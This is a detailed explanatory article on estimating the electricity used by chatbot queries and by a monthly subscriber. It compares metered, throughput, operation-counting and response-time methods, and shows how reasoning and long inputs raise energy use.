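# How much electricity a chatbot subscriber uses per month, and why the subscription price is a poor guide

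## The question, the units and how a chatbot uses electricity

A chatbot subscription is a flat monthly payment, commonly about $20, for access to a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a user's messages. The model runs on servers in a data centre, so the electricity it uses doesn't appear on the subscriber's own meter. How much electricity does one subscriber use in a month, and can it be estimated from the subscription price, which pays for electricity among other things?

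Global Footprint Network, which estimates how much of the planet's resources people use, published *Digging Deeper* in August 2026, a note on the electricity behind its own AI-assisted studies. The note prints a language model's reply to the organisation's questions, including how much electricity a basic subscriber uses per month and whether the subscription might not even cover the cost of the energy. Much of the reply is correct, and one of its worked examples is useful below, but it is a chatbot's summary of other people's research, and the research itself is a better source.

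### Watts and watt-hours

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses electricity. A watt-hour (Wh) is a unit of energy, the amount a one-watt device uses in an hour. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt bulb, which uses 200 Wh in five hours. That is 0.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on household bills. The same bulb uses 0.3 Wh, a common estimate for one ordinary chatbot query, in 27 seconds.

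Engineers who measure chips often work in joules instead. A joule is one watt for one second, and 3,600 of them make a watt-hour.

The distinction matters because the best-known number about AI hardware is a power rating. Nvidia's H100, a chip many AI companies have used to run their models, is rated at 700 watts. To calculate the energy a query uses, we also need to know how long the chip spends on it and what share of the chip's work during that time goes to that query rather than to other people's.

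### From a question to an answer

A query here means one user message and the model's complete answer to it. Software first splits the message into tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that an OpenAI token averages 0.75 words, so a 500-token answer is about 375 words long. The input can be much longer than the user's latest message because it may include earlier turns of the conversation and attached documents.

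The model then works in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the input tokens in parallel and caches intermediate results for each one to use when generating the reply. Processing so many tokens at once keeps the chip's arithmetic units fully busy. Prefill therefore draws a lot of power but finishes quickly, as *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains.

In the second phase, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chip fetches the cache and the model's weights (the billions of numbers fixed during training) from memory, then does comparatively little arithmetic with them. The chip draws less power than in prefill, but decode may take hundreds or thousands of steps. In a Microsoft study, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and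 colleagues (2025) note that decode often accounts for most of the energy used in real workloads. This is most plausible for short questions. Prefill accounts for a larger share when inputs are long, and *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) argues that existing estimates have neglected it.

Operators run many users' queries through the same chips at once, which is called batching, so that each fetch of the model's weights produces tokens for many people instead of one. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) notes that the parallel work in decode comes mostly from other people's requests, whereas in prefill it comes from the many positions of a single input. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of batching on energy use. Larger batches made the chips draw more power, but the energy per token could fall by a factor of three to five, levelling off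 once the chips were close to fully used.

Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, split the energy used by a batch of requests into a fixed part, which covers prefill and setup, and a step that recurs with every output token. In one test they gave a one-billion-parameter model sixteen requests at once, each with an input of about 4,000 tokens. The whole batch used 1,190 joules when each answer was 10 tokens long, and 5,930 joules when each was 512 tokens long. Each step therefore used about 9.4 joules for the whole batch, or 0.6 joules per token for each user, on top of the batch's fixed energy use of roughly 1,100 joules.

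So the longer answers used five times as much energy in total, but the energy per output token fell from 7.46 joules to 0.72 because the fixed energy use was spread over more tokens. Even on one chip, a model's energy per token varies with the length of the input, the length of the answer and the size of the batch, and these interact. With 10-token answers, increasing the batch from one request to sixteen cut the energy per token more than sixfold when inputs were about 500 tokens long, but only by a factor of 1.17 when they were about 4,000, presumably because a long input already keeps the chip busy. The model in this test is far smaller than those behind paid chatbots, and the figures cover only the chip, so the pattern applies to paid chatbots better than the numbers do.

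### Why waiting time is a poor meter

A subscriber sees only the delay before an answer, sometimes with a label giving the seconds the model spent "thinking". Multiplying that delay by the wattage of a chip can give a misleading estimate of the electricity used. In an example from Global Footprint Network, an answer took 1 minute 45 seconds. At 700 watts, 105 seconds comes to 73,500 joules, or about 20 Wh.

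The calculation is wrong, as the note itself points out, because the user shared the chip with others. Large models also usually run across several chips, so a better estimate starts with a whole server. Oviedo and colleagues model a server with eight H100s that draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, and typically about 70% of that, or 7.1 kilowatts. At the typical rate, it uses about 208 Wh in 105 seconds. If 64 similar requests share the server the whole time, each accounts for 3.3 Wh. With 256 requests, each accounts for 0.8 Wh. These batch sizes are only illustrations, but the 20 Wh answer is too high if more than about ten requests share the server. Ten is a small batch; Chung and colleagues ran a mid-sized model on a single newer chip with batches of up to 512 ordinary conversations, or 128 long reasoning problems.

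Part of the delay may not involve the model, since a request can wait in a queue, travel over a network, or pause for a web search. Epoch AI estimates that a typical query takes about one second of H100 time in total, though the user waits considerably longer.

A more serious problem for the stopwatch method is that time and energy can move in opposite directions. A larger batch slows responses for every user in it, because each step involves more work, but it also lowers the energy per token. If two services run the same model, the slower one may well use less energy per token.

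Some researchers have tried to make time a usable measure of electricity use. In *This Is Taking Too Long*, Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) ran two small models from the French company Mistral on their own hardware, eight prompts at a time, and recorded the average power. They then multiplied that power by the time Mistral's online service needed for the same prompts. The method assumes that well-used hardware draws roughly constant power, which is reasonable. But this is of limited help when nobody outside the company knows how many users share that power, and Krupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish which chips the service runs on. Still, when the same model thinks for longer on a similar task, it has generally written more tokens and used more energy. This supports ranking one's own queries by energy use, but not estimating their watt-hours.

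### What to count

Even with perfect meters, two people could report different electricity use for the same query if they chose different system boundaries, meaning they differed on what to count. The possible boundaries form a set of layers, each enclosing the one before. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the four inner layers for Google's Gemini assistant, and their breakdown shows roughly how much each layer contributes.

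| Layer | What it adds | Share of the electricity for a median Gemini text prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The AI processors doing the calculations | 58% |
| Rest of the server | Ordinary processors and memory | 25% |
| Idle machines | Spare capacity for surges and breakdowns | 10% |
| Cooling and power losses | Everything else in the building | 8% |
| Training | Electricity for developing the model | Not counted |
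| Hardware manufacture | Energy for making chips and servers | Not counted |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) An estimate that counts only the working chips would have to be multiplied by about 1.7 to match Google's total, and the factor will differ for other operators. Ostrovsky writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI overview from July 2026, that the chips use less than half of the power in an AI data centre and that much of the rest goes to cooling.

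The usual way to add the fourth layer is to multiply by power usage effectiveness, or PUE. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) defines it as the total electricity of the facility divided by the electricity of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Google's average is 1.09, so each kilowatt-hour of computing adds 0.09 kWh of cooling and losses. Oviedo and colleagues allow for values from about 1.05 to 1.40 at large operators. Because PUE is a multiplier, any error in the estimate for the servers carries through to the total.

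Estimates leave out idle machines more often than any of the other three inner layers. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compiles 134 published estimates of the energy used by AI tasks, only one of which counts idle capacity in full. Bahi attributes most of the disagreement among published figures to the choice of layers and the kind of task studied, and comparatively little to physics.

An estimate also depends on which computations it counts as part of the query. Besides the main model, a message may pass through smaller models that screen it for safety or decide which model should answer. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting framework for companies, calls this choice the workload boundary and warns that an estimate that covers only the main model will be too low. Elsworth and colleagues included these supporting models.

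The energy for the two outer layers, training and server manufacture, is harder to assign to individual queries. Training takes place before subscribers use the model, and another query does not add to it. Giving each query a share means dividing the training energy by all the text the model will produce over its lifetime, an amount that developers of leading models do not disclose. The framework therefore recommends reporting training separately. Manufacturing energy similarly has to be spread over the years a server stays in use. Both the framework and Google's study exclude the subscriber's own phone or laptop.

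### Two routes to a monthly figure

The first route runs from use to energy. One lists the kinds of task a subscriber gives the chatbot, counts each kind, and adds up:

*monthly energy = the sum, over all kinds of task, of the number of tasks × the mean energy of one such task*

Suppose, for illustration, that a subscriber asks 600 short questions in a month at 0.3 Wh each and runs 20 heavy jobs at 10 Wh each. The questions use 180 Wh and the jobs use 200 Wh, for a total of 0.38 kWh. Because the 20 jobs use more electricity than the 600 questions, the two kinds have to be counted separately, and the number of queries a month is not enough to estimate electricity use.

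Calculating a monthly total requires the mean energy per query, which can be multiplied by the number of queries. Companies may prefer to publish the median, the middle value when queries are ranked by energy use. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical query, but multiplying it can give the wrong total. If nine queries use 0.2 Wh each and a tenth uses 5 Wh, the ten use 6.8 Wh in total, while ten times the median is only 2 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of very demanding prompts pulls the mean upwards, but those prompts still count towards somebody's monthly total.

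This bottom-up method adds up the electricity used by each task in a month. A top-down estimate takes the electricity used by a whole service and divides it among the users. It includes idle machines and other overheads that a sum of single queries can miss, but it gives only an average, which doesn't show how much any particular user consumes.

The second method estimates energy use from money, and it has three versions. The simplest divides the subscription price by the price of a kilowatt-hour, which gives the amount of electricity the fee could buy if it were spent on nothing else. Another starts from the prices that AI companies charge software developers per million tokens and assumes that a more expensive token uses more energy. The third, taken from carbon accounting, multiplies the money spent by the average emissions per dollar in some sector of the economy, then converts the resulting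 weight of carbon dioxide into an amount of electricity.

All three are attractive because prices are public and energy data mostly are not. But each depends on a stable relationship between dollars and watt-hours, which a flat subscription is unlikely to provide, because someone who sends ten messages a month pays the same $20 as someone who sends three thousand.

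## How the electricity of one chatbot query is estimated

Estimating a subscriber's monthly electricity use starts with the energy of one task. The simplest task is an ordinary text question with an answer of a few hundred words. There are four main ways to estimate the energy this takes. The company that runs the chatbot can meter its own machines. Outsiders can divide a server's power by the number of tokens it writes per second, count the calculations an answer requires, or work backwards from how quickly the chatbot replies. The best-known results for 2025 models that answer without long reasoning lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The similarity of these results is limited evidence that they are accurate, because the estimates cover different things, share some assumptions, and describe models that are now more than a year old.

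### Metering by the provider

The best-documented figure comes from Google. Elsworth and colleagues listed every model behind the Gemini app, identified the machines running them, recorded the power at each machine's power supply, and divided the energy among the prompts:

*energy per prompt = (the sum, over all machines and hours, of power × time × PUE) ÷ number of prompts*

The researchers did this over at least a day, so prompts that straddle the start or end of the period hardly affect the result. They estimated that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh, including 0.14 Wh for the chips alone. The figure excludes networks outside the data centre, which Google does not control, and the network inside it, whose energy use the researchers judged negligible for text.

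Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 Wh when they imitated the conditions of a typical benchmark by counting only the chips' electricity, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres.

To find Google's median energy per prompt, Elsworth and colleagues ranked models rather than individual prompts. They calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ordered the models by that average, and counted prompts up the ranking until they reached the halfway point. The published figure is the average for the model at that point.

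Suppose a small model answers 40% of prompts at an average of 0.10 Wh, a medium one answers 35% at 0.24 Wh, and a large one answers 25% at 1.50 Wh. The halfway prompt belongs to the medium model, so the published "median" is that model's average, 0.24 Wh, while the mean over all prompts is 0.50 Wh. A very long prompt raises the published figure slightly if the medium model answers it, but not if the large model does. If the company moved 11% of all prompts from the medium model to the small one, the published figure would fall from 0.24 to 0.10 Wh, although the mean would only fall from 0.50 to 0.48 Wh.

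Google says the electricity used by its median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh a year earlier. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Some of the factor of 23 may come from the median prompt moving to a smaller model, which would save electricity for Google but not for a subscriber who keeps choosing the largest one. The paper doesn't give the mix of models or the length of prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from this shift.

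Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a similar number in a June 2025 blog post, writing that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not explain the number in the post. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, asks what counts as a query, which model Altman meant, what period the average covers, and whether the figure includes cooling and storage. If "average" means the mean, Altman's figure would be better than Google's median for estimating a monthly total, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

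The French developer Mistral did a life-cycle study with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives emissions of 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, but does not give the electricity used in watt-hours. The total includes a share of the emissions from manufacturing the servers. Mistral had to approximate this share, which it calls a significant portion of the impact.

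Converting the emissions into electricity requires knowing what share came from electricity use and the carbon intensity of the power supply, and Mistral published neither. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity at 345 grams per kWh, the average Elsworth and colleagues give for the grids that supplied Google in 2024, the answer would have used 3.3 Wh. If half came from manufacturing, it would have used 1.7 Wh. Both numbers would be higher on a cleaner grid, where the same emissions correspond to more electricity. Mistral's study is therefore useful on carbon, but it can't be used to confirm or refute an estimate in watt-hours.

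### Server power and throughput

Researchers without access to a company's meters can start from a whole server instead. If they know how much power it draws and how many tokens it writes per second for all its users together, they can calculate the energy per token and multiply by the length of an answer. Oviedo and colleagues, whose Microsoft study has since appeared in the journal *Joule*, use this equation for present-day systems:

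*energy in Wh = PUE × server power in kW × output tokens ÷ (3.6 × tokens per second)*

The 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. (The full equation has one more divisor, for future efficiency gains, which the researchers set to one in their baseline.)

If the server with eight H100s draws its typical 7.14 kW and writes 2,300 tokens per second across all users, a 300-token answer takes up 0.13 seconds of its time and uses 0.93 kilojoules. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, cooling and losses raise that to 1.12 kilojoules. Dividing by 3.6 to convert to watt-hours gives 0.31 Wh.

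The 2,300 tokens per second in this example is an illustrative figure, calculated backwards from the study's median rather than measured. It is plausible given the benchmarks that Oviedo and colleagues collected, which used inputs of 500 tokens and answers of 2,000. In those benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 generated 1,300 tokens per second on ten H100s, and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra generated 5,200 on eight. For the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (weights), two sources give 2,050 and 3,662 tokens per second, also on eight chips. The energy estimate for one model on one type of server can therefore differ by a factor of 1.8 depending on which benchmark the researcher uses.

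Oviedo and colleagues simulated 10,000 queries, drawing the answer length, server power and PUE at random from plausible ranges and calculating the throughput from the benchmarks. They fixed the input at 500 tokens and the median answer at 300. For three open models (whose weights anyone can download) with more than 200 billion parameters, the median estimate was 0.31 Wh per query, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

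Much of that interquartile range reflects real differences between short and long answers, and the rest reflects uncertainty about servers and buildings, so it is not simply a margin of error. A quarter of the simulated queries use more than 0.60 Wh, which pulls the mean well above the median. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion such queries would take 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh each, including a factor of 1.31 for uneven demand, spare servers and networking. Without that factor, the mean is about 0.56 Wh, still 1.8 times the median. A monthly total for ordinary questions based on this study should therefore use a figure closer to 0.7 Wh per query than to 0.3 Wh.

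The method's weak point is its assumption that servers run at or near full capacity, as they did in the benchmarks. A company that keeps servers half empty to guarantee quick replies will use more energy per token. The method also uses open models in place of the closed ones that most subscribers use. This matters a good deal because the medians for individual open models range from 0.06 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B, a sparse model from Mistral, to 0.63 Wh for DeepSeek-R1.

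### Why tests without batching come out too high

Measurements on real hardware can be less accurate than simulations for estimating the electricity use of a commercial service. AI Energy Score, a public ranking of open models, runs one request at a time. According to Elsworth and colleagues, its makers chose this to keep models comparable. Each request is therefore assigned all the energy that batching, which processes many requests together, would divide among them.

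For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, AI Energy Score measured 1.72 Wh per query. Oviedo and colleagues reduce this to 1.01 Wh because they assume large deployments use a more compact number format. Their own estimate for the same model is 0.09 Wh, about one-eleventh of the adjusted figure. The International Energy Agency's estimates, which also leave out batching, are about 20 times the study's for Mixtral and nearly four times the study's for DeepSeek-R1. The study's claim that some well-known figures are 4 to 20 times too high comes from these comparisons.

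ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that Chung and others maintain, measures the electricity chips use while serving many requests together. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama it gives 0.04 Wh, even lower than the simulation. For the 405-billion-parameter version it gives 0.21 Wh for answers averaging 367 tokens. These figures cover only the chips, and Google's breakdown suggests multiplying by 1.7 to include everything else. That brings the larger model to 0.36 Wh, close to the 0.39 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues get for the same model. This is probably the best check on the throughput method, since the model is known and ML.ENERGY has measured its chips' electricity use.

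Even good benchmarks go out of date quickly, though. In 2025 reporters at *MIT Technology Review* took ML.ENERGY measurements of the same large Llama model, doubled them to cover the rest of the data centre, and got the 6,706 joules (1.9 Wh) per response that Willison quotes. The chips alone account for 0.9 Wh of that, more than four times the benchmark's later figure. Different prompts and settings and better serving software may each explain some of the drop.

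### Counting calculations

Epoch AI estimated the energy of a ChatGPT query in February 2025, before Altman and Google published their figures. It started from the number of operations a language model does to write one token, which is about two (one multiplication and one addition) for each parameter the model uses. OpenAI has never disclosed the size of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, so Epoch AI assumed 400 billion parameters. It also assumed that a quarter of them are used for each token, as is common in models that send each token through only some of their parts.

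The rest is a chain of multiplications:

1. A 500-token answer takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion operations, or 100 trillion.
2. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations per second, so at full speed it would need 0.1 seconds.
3. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 10% utilisation, the answer takes one second of chip time.
4. A chip's share of the server and building comes to at most 1,500 watts. At 70% of that, one second uses 1,050 joules, which is 0.29 Wh.

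Epoch AI chose several assumptions that push its estimate up. Answers in a dataset of real chatbot conversations average under 270 tokens, and using that length lowers the estimate to about 0.16 Wh. But if utilisation were 5% instead of 10%, the estimate would double. Other combinations of assumptions that Epoch AI considers give results as low as 0.1 Wh or as high as 1 to 4 Wh. The higher range includes the widely repeated 2023 figure of 2.9 Wh, which assumed older chips and much longer texts.

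Utilisation is the least certain input. Epoch AI supports its 10% figure partly with the price of using the 405-billion-parameter Llama. Companies hosting the model charged about $3.50 per million output tokens, while renting enough H100 time to generate them at full utilisation would have cost 22 cents. This implies that the chips ran at about 6% of their arithmetic capacity if the companies made no profit, and at a higher percentage if they made some. Ten percent is a reasonable guess on this evidence, and the electricity estimate is inversely proportional to it.

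The number of operations is a poor guide to a chip's energy use when most of the energy goes into moving data. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts memory traffic as well. For an H100, it uses 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit fetched from memory. Applied to Epoch AI's 100 billion active parameters at 16 bits each, these values give about 0.1 joules per token for arithmetic and 19 joules for fetching the parameters. If each fetch serves only one user, a 500-token answer uses 2.6 Wh on the chip alone. If 64 users share each fetch, each answer uses 0.055 Wh. This estimate is crude, since different users' tokens may need different parts of the model, but it shows why a chip's utilisation depends on how many people are using the model at that moment.

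Estimates that count memory traffic also involve guesswork. Vartziotis and colleagues don't model batching explicitly, and they tune several factors in their equations to match other researchers' energy measurements. They also count six operations per parameter, whereas Epoch AI counts two. Six is the usual number for training, which involves an extra pass through the model. Their method is better suited to comparing models than to predicting how much electricity a subscriber's question uses.

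### Working back from response speed

The fourth method needs no knowledge of the model at all, at least on the face of it. Anyone can time a chatbot's reply. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, took public data on the speed of 30 models and calculated:

*energy = (waiting time before the first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second) × the request's share of server power × PUE*

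For GPT-4o, with 100 input tokens and 300 output tokens, they got 0.42 Wh, give or take 0.13.

Timing a reply gives only the first bracket of the equation. To estimate the request's share of server power, Jegham and colleagues had to guess which chips OpenAI uses, how many of them run the model, how hard they work, and how many requests they handle at once. They assumed eight requests at once because most models start replying within a second, which earlier studies associate with batches of 4 to 16. Under their assumptions, a request to a large model accounts for roughly 0.7 kW while it runs, so 0.42 Wh corresponds to a reply of about two seconds. If 64 requests shared the server at the same speed and power, the estimate would be 0.05 Wh per request.

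This is a more careful version of the stopwatch method, but it has the same flaw. A slow reply may come from old chips, which use more energy per token, or from a large batch, which uses less. Jegham and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o mini, a smaller and much cheaper model, replied more slowly than GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service. They concluded that it runs on older A100 chips, and so estimated that it uses as much energy as GPT-4o for short answers and nearly a fifth more for long ones. They may be right, but a company could equally well serve its cheap model in large batches, and then the smaller model would use far less energy. The paper's statistical tests show that OpenAI and Microsoft serve GPT-4o mini at different speeds, but not why.

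The open models in the same study allow a more direct check. For the same short task, the method gives 1.10 Wh for Llama 3.1 and 0.25 Wh for Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters. Since the models are the same size and come from the same developer, the more than fourfold gap probably reflects how fast the companies hosting them run them, rather than a real difference in energy use. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the method gives 1.99 Wh, five times the 0.39 Wh from the throughput method and more than nine times ML.ENERGY's chip measurement. Given these errors on models that other people have measured, the method's reasonable figure for GPT-4o may be partly luck.

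Researchers at the University of Rhode Island, where Jegham and several co-authors work, later applied the approach to GPT-5. They estimated that a 1,000-token answer uses just over 18 Wh on average and up to 40 Wh, compared with 2.1 Wh for GPT-4, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher*. They again multiplied response time by the hardware's estimated power, assuming H100 or H200 chips in Microsoft's data centres. Tom's Hardware notes that the result is wrong if OpenAI was using Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

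If the laboratory assumed about the same 0.7 kW per request, an average of 18 Wh means that the average reply took about a minute and a half. A reply that long probably includes a lot of hidden reasoning, so GPT-5 may well have used several times more energy than its predecessor on this task. The relative increase is easier to believe than the 18 Wh figure, which depends directly on the assumed batch size. The 18 Wh figure is also a poor estimate for a quick question that GPT-5 can answer without reasoning.

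In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released CLEER, a method that tries to replace some of these guesses with measurements when estimating the energy use of closed models such as GPT and Claude. Its researchers ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models, varying the hardware and batch size. They match each closed model to the open models whose observed performance is most similar, and estimate its energy use from the measurements of those models. The researchers can't take such measurements on Google's own chips, so their estimates for Gemini start from Google's published figure for chip energy and can't be used to check that figure.

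Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* is a clear improvement on assuming a batch size of eight in every case, though its energy figures for closed models are still inferred from outside the company. Its default for data-center overhead, a PUE of 1.45, is also on the high side, though users can change it. For the same servers, it gives a total about a third higher than Google's PUE of 1.09 would.

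### What each figure counts

All of the estimates below include the AI chips, and none includes training.

| Estimate | Result | Answer | Rest of server | Idle machines | Cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues, Gemini | 0.24 Wh | Median text prompt, length unpublished | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altman, ChatGPT | 0.34 Wh | "Average" query, undefined | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
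| Mistral AI, Le Chat | 1.14 g CO2e, no Wh | 400 tokens | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Oviedo and colleagues, large open models | 0.31 Wh | Median of 300 tokens | Yes | Only in the total for a billion queries | Yes |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4o | 0.3 Wh | 500 tokens | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0.42 Wh | 300 tokens | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rhode Island, GPT-5, in Tom's Hardware | 18 Wh | 1,000 tokens | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
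| ML.ENERGY, Llama 3.1 405B | 0.21 Wh | Average of 367 tokens | No | No | No |
| AI Energy Score, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 Wh, adjusted | One request at a time | No | No | No |

Estimates differ partly because they count different equipment. Adding idle machines and networking to the Microsoft estimate would raise it from 0.31 to 0.41 Wh, and extending a chip-only figure to the whole data centre multiplies it by about 1.7. The number of queries processed together (batching) and the choice of model can matter more, since each can change the result tenfold.

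### How much the agreement near 0.3 Wh proves

Estimates from Google, OpenAI, Epoch AI and Microsoft researchers all fall between 0.24 and 0.34 Wh per query, and to some extent they independently confirm one another. Google measured its figure with meters. Epoch AI calculated its estimate and published it six months before Google's, so it can't have adjusted its assumptions to match.

The other matches are weaker evidence. Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft present the agreement with earlier figures as support for their model, but they already knew those figures and had considerable freedom in choosing the typical answer length and which open models to include. They also note that nearly all the production-scale figures they compiled fall within their interquartile range, but the top of that range is almost four times the bottom, so falling within it is not hard. The outside estimates also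 share inputs. Epoch AI and the Microsoft team both assume H100 servers running at about 70% of maximum power, so if that assumption is wrong, both estimates are off in the same direction.

The estimates agree less closely than they appear to, because they describe different things. Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh is for 500 tokens and the Microsoft median is for 300. Scaled to 300 tokens, Epoch AI's estimate is about 0.18 Wh, less than half the 0.42 Wh that Jegham and colleagues give for the same model and length. Google's figure is a median for its own mix of models, on different chips, and it fell 33-fold in a year. In May 2024 it was about 8 Wh, which matches none of the other estimates.

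An ordinary text answer from a large 2025 model on a busy commercial service used a few tenths of a watt-hour, though the evidence isn't precise enough to tell 0.2 Wh from 0.5 Wh. The metered figure and measurements of open models run with batching both support this estimate. Higher estimates for such answers mostly come from tests without batching or from guesses about it.

### Whether it describes the models of late 2026

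People still quote these numbers as current. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026), published at the end of October 2026, puts an ordinary chatbot answer at about a third of a watt-hour. It cites Altman, Google and Epoch AI, and the newest of these three sources covers May 2025.

The energy needed for a given answer has probably fallen since. In one standard test with the large Llama model, a Blackwell chip generated about three times as many tokens per second as an H100. Oviedo and colleagues expect better chips, serving software and models to together cut the energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20, which would lower their median to between 0.02 and 0.04 Wh. This projection assumes answers of the same length and models of similar ability, but companies can use the efficiency gains to run larger models instead.

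The Sustainable AI Group found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. Its researchers gave every model the same number of tokens, so the result isn't explained by newer models writing more. This is evidence against assuming that today's leading models use less electricity just because they are newer. It isn't conclusive, because the method uses open models as stand-ins for proprietary ones and could miss efficiency gains that a company keeps private.

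In the same comparison, the energy used for an identical task varied by a factor of more than 30 depending on the model, which is a better reason to distrust any single figure for 2026. Top-tier models, such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, used nearly four times as much on average as lighter ones such as Haiku and Terra. For a short answer without long reasoning, 0.3 Wh is still a sensible placeholder if one allows for an error of at least a factor of three in either direction. It is probably too low for a subscriber who always picks the most capable model.

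### What providers disclose

The companies have data that would settle most of this. Willison recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all declined to give useful numbers when the *MIT Technology Review* reporters asked in 2025. Google published its study that August. As of late September 2026, no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). Google's median covers a whole product, Altman gave no method for his average, and Mistral's study of a single model reports grams, not units of energy. The surveys of earlier estimates by Elsworth and colleagues and by Oviedo and colleagues list no figure from Anthropic.

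Boris Gamazaychikov, who heads the Sustainable AI Group, told Heatmap News that if providers think the group's estimates are really wrong, they can prove it with data. Each model's mean energy per input and output token, published with the date and what the measurement includes, would be enough to estimate a subscriber's electricity use from their token counts.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to document their energy consumption, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Regulators can also consider energy use when they decide whether a model poses a "systemic risk", a category that brings stricter duties. Developers must show the documentation to the authorities on request, but the Act does not require them to publish it, so European subscribers have no more information than American ones.

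## Why long, reasoning and agent tasks use far more

The figure of about 0.3 Wh applies to a short question that a model answers without long reasoning. A single message can use a hundred times as much if the model must first read a 200-page report, and several hundred times as much if the message starts a long programming job. Energy use rises when the model reads more tokens, writes more tokens, or runs many times before it finishes. An agent, a system in which a model repeatedly calls tools and itself to complete one request, usually does all three.

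### Reasoning

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The user often doesn't see this text, but the model still has to generate it. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) therefore assumes that reasoning changes the number of tokens in an answer but not the energy needed to generate each one. That is a fair approximation, though later tokens take somewhat more energy because the model has to process more preceding text.

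Oviedo and colleagues simulated reasoning by raising the median answer length from 300 tokens to 5,000. For large open models, the median energy rose to 3.91 Wh, 13 times the 0.31 Wh of an ordinary query, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. The benchmarks behind the simulation stop at 4,000 output tokens, and the researchers assumed that servers keep the same speed beyond that. They acknowledge that the estimate is probably too low for very long answers, because real servers slow down as the text grows.

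The mean is again well above the median. If a tenth of queries are long, Oviedo and colleagues' total for a billion queries rises from 0.73 to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. The average long query would then use about 10 Wh, including spare servers and networking, and this mean is the better figure for a monthly total. The ML.ENERGY benchmark gives results in the same range. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, DeepSeek-R1 used 7.45 Wh per answer, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens. Multiplying by 1.7 to include the rest of the data centre raises that to about 13 Wh.

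Reasoning models generate more tokens, but how many more depends heavily on the question. When Epoch AI tried five questions from its author's chat history in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini generated about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Llopis-Garcia uses a multiplier of 25, with a range from 10 to 50, and cites AI Energy Score's finding that reasoning takes about 30 times as much energy on average. Everyday questions probably need much less reasoning than benchmark problems, which would explain most of the difference between these figures. For someone who leaves reasoning switched on for recipes and emails, the multiplier may be closer to Epoch AI's figure.

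The average also depends on how often people use reasoning. In February and March 2025, 5% of conversations on Anthropic's Claude website used it. If reasoning multiplies a message's output by 25, that share raises the average output per message by a factor of 2.2. A share of 24%, which Llopis-Garcia also tests, raises it by a factor of 6.8. The 5% figure is probably out of date, because major chatbots have since made reasoning models the default.

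### Long inputs

A long input can also make a request use much more electricity, even if the answer is short. Epoch AI estimated that a query with a 500-token answer uses about 2.5 Wh when the input is 10,000 tokens, the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh when the input is 100,000 tokens, or roughly 200 pages.

Ten times the input takes 16 times the energy because part of the work grows with the square of the length. When the model reads a text, it computes how each token relates to the others, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. These estimates rest on Epoch AI's early-2025 assumptions about GPT-4o. If energy grew with the square of the length, a million tokens would use about 100 times as much as 100,000. Google was already offering million-token inputs, and Epoch AI takes this as a sign that Google, at least, had found a more efficient way to process them.

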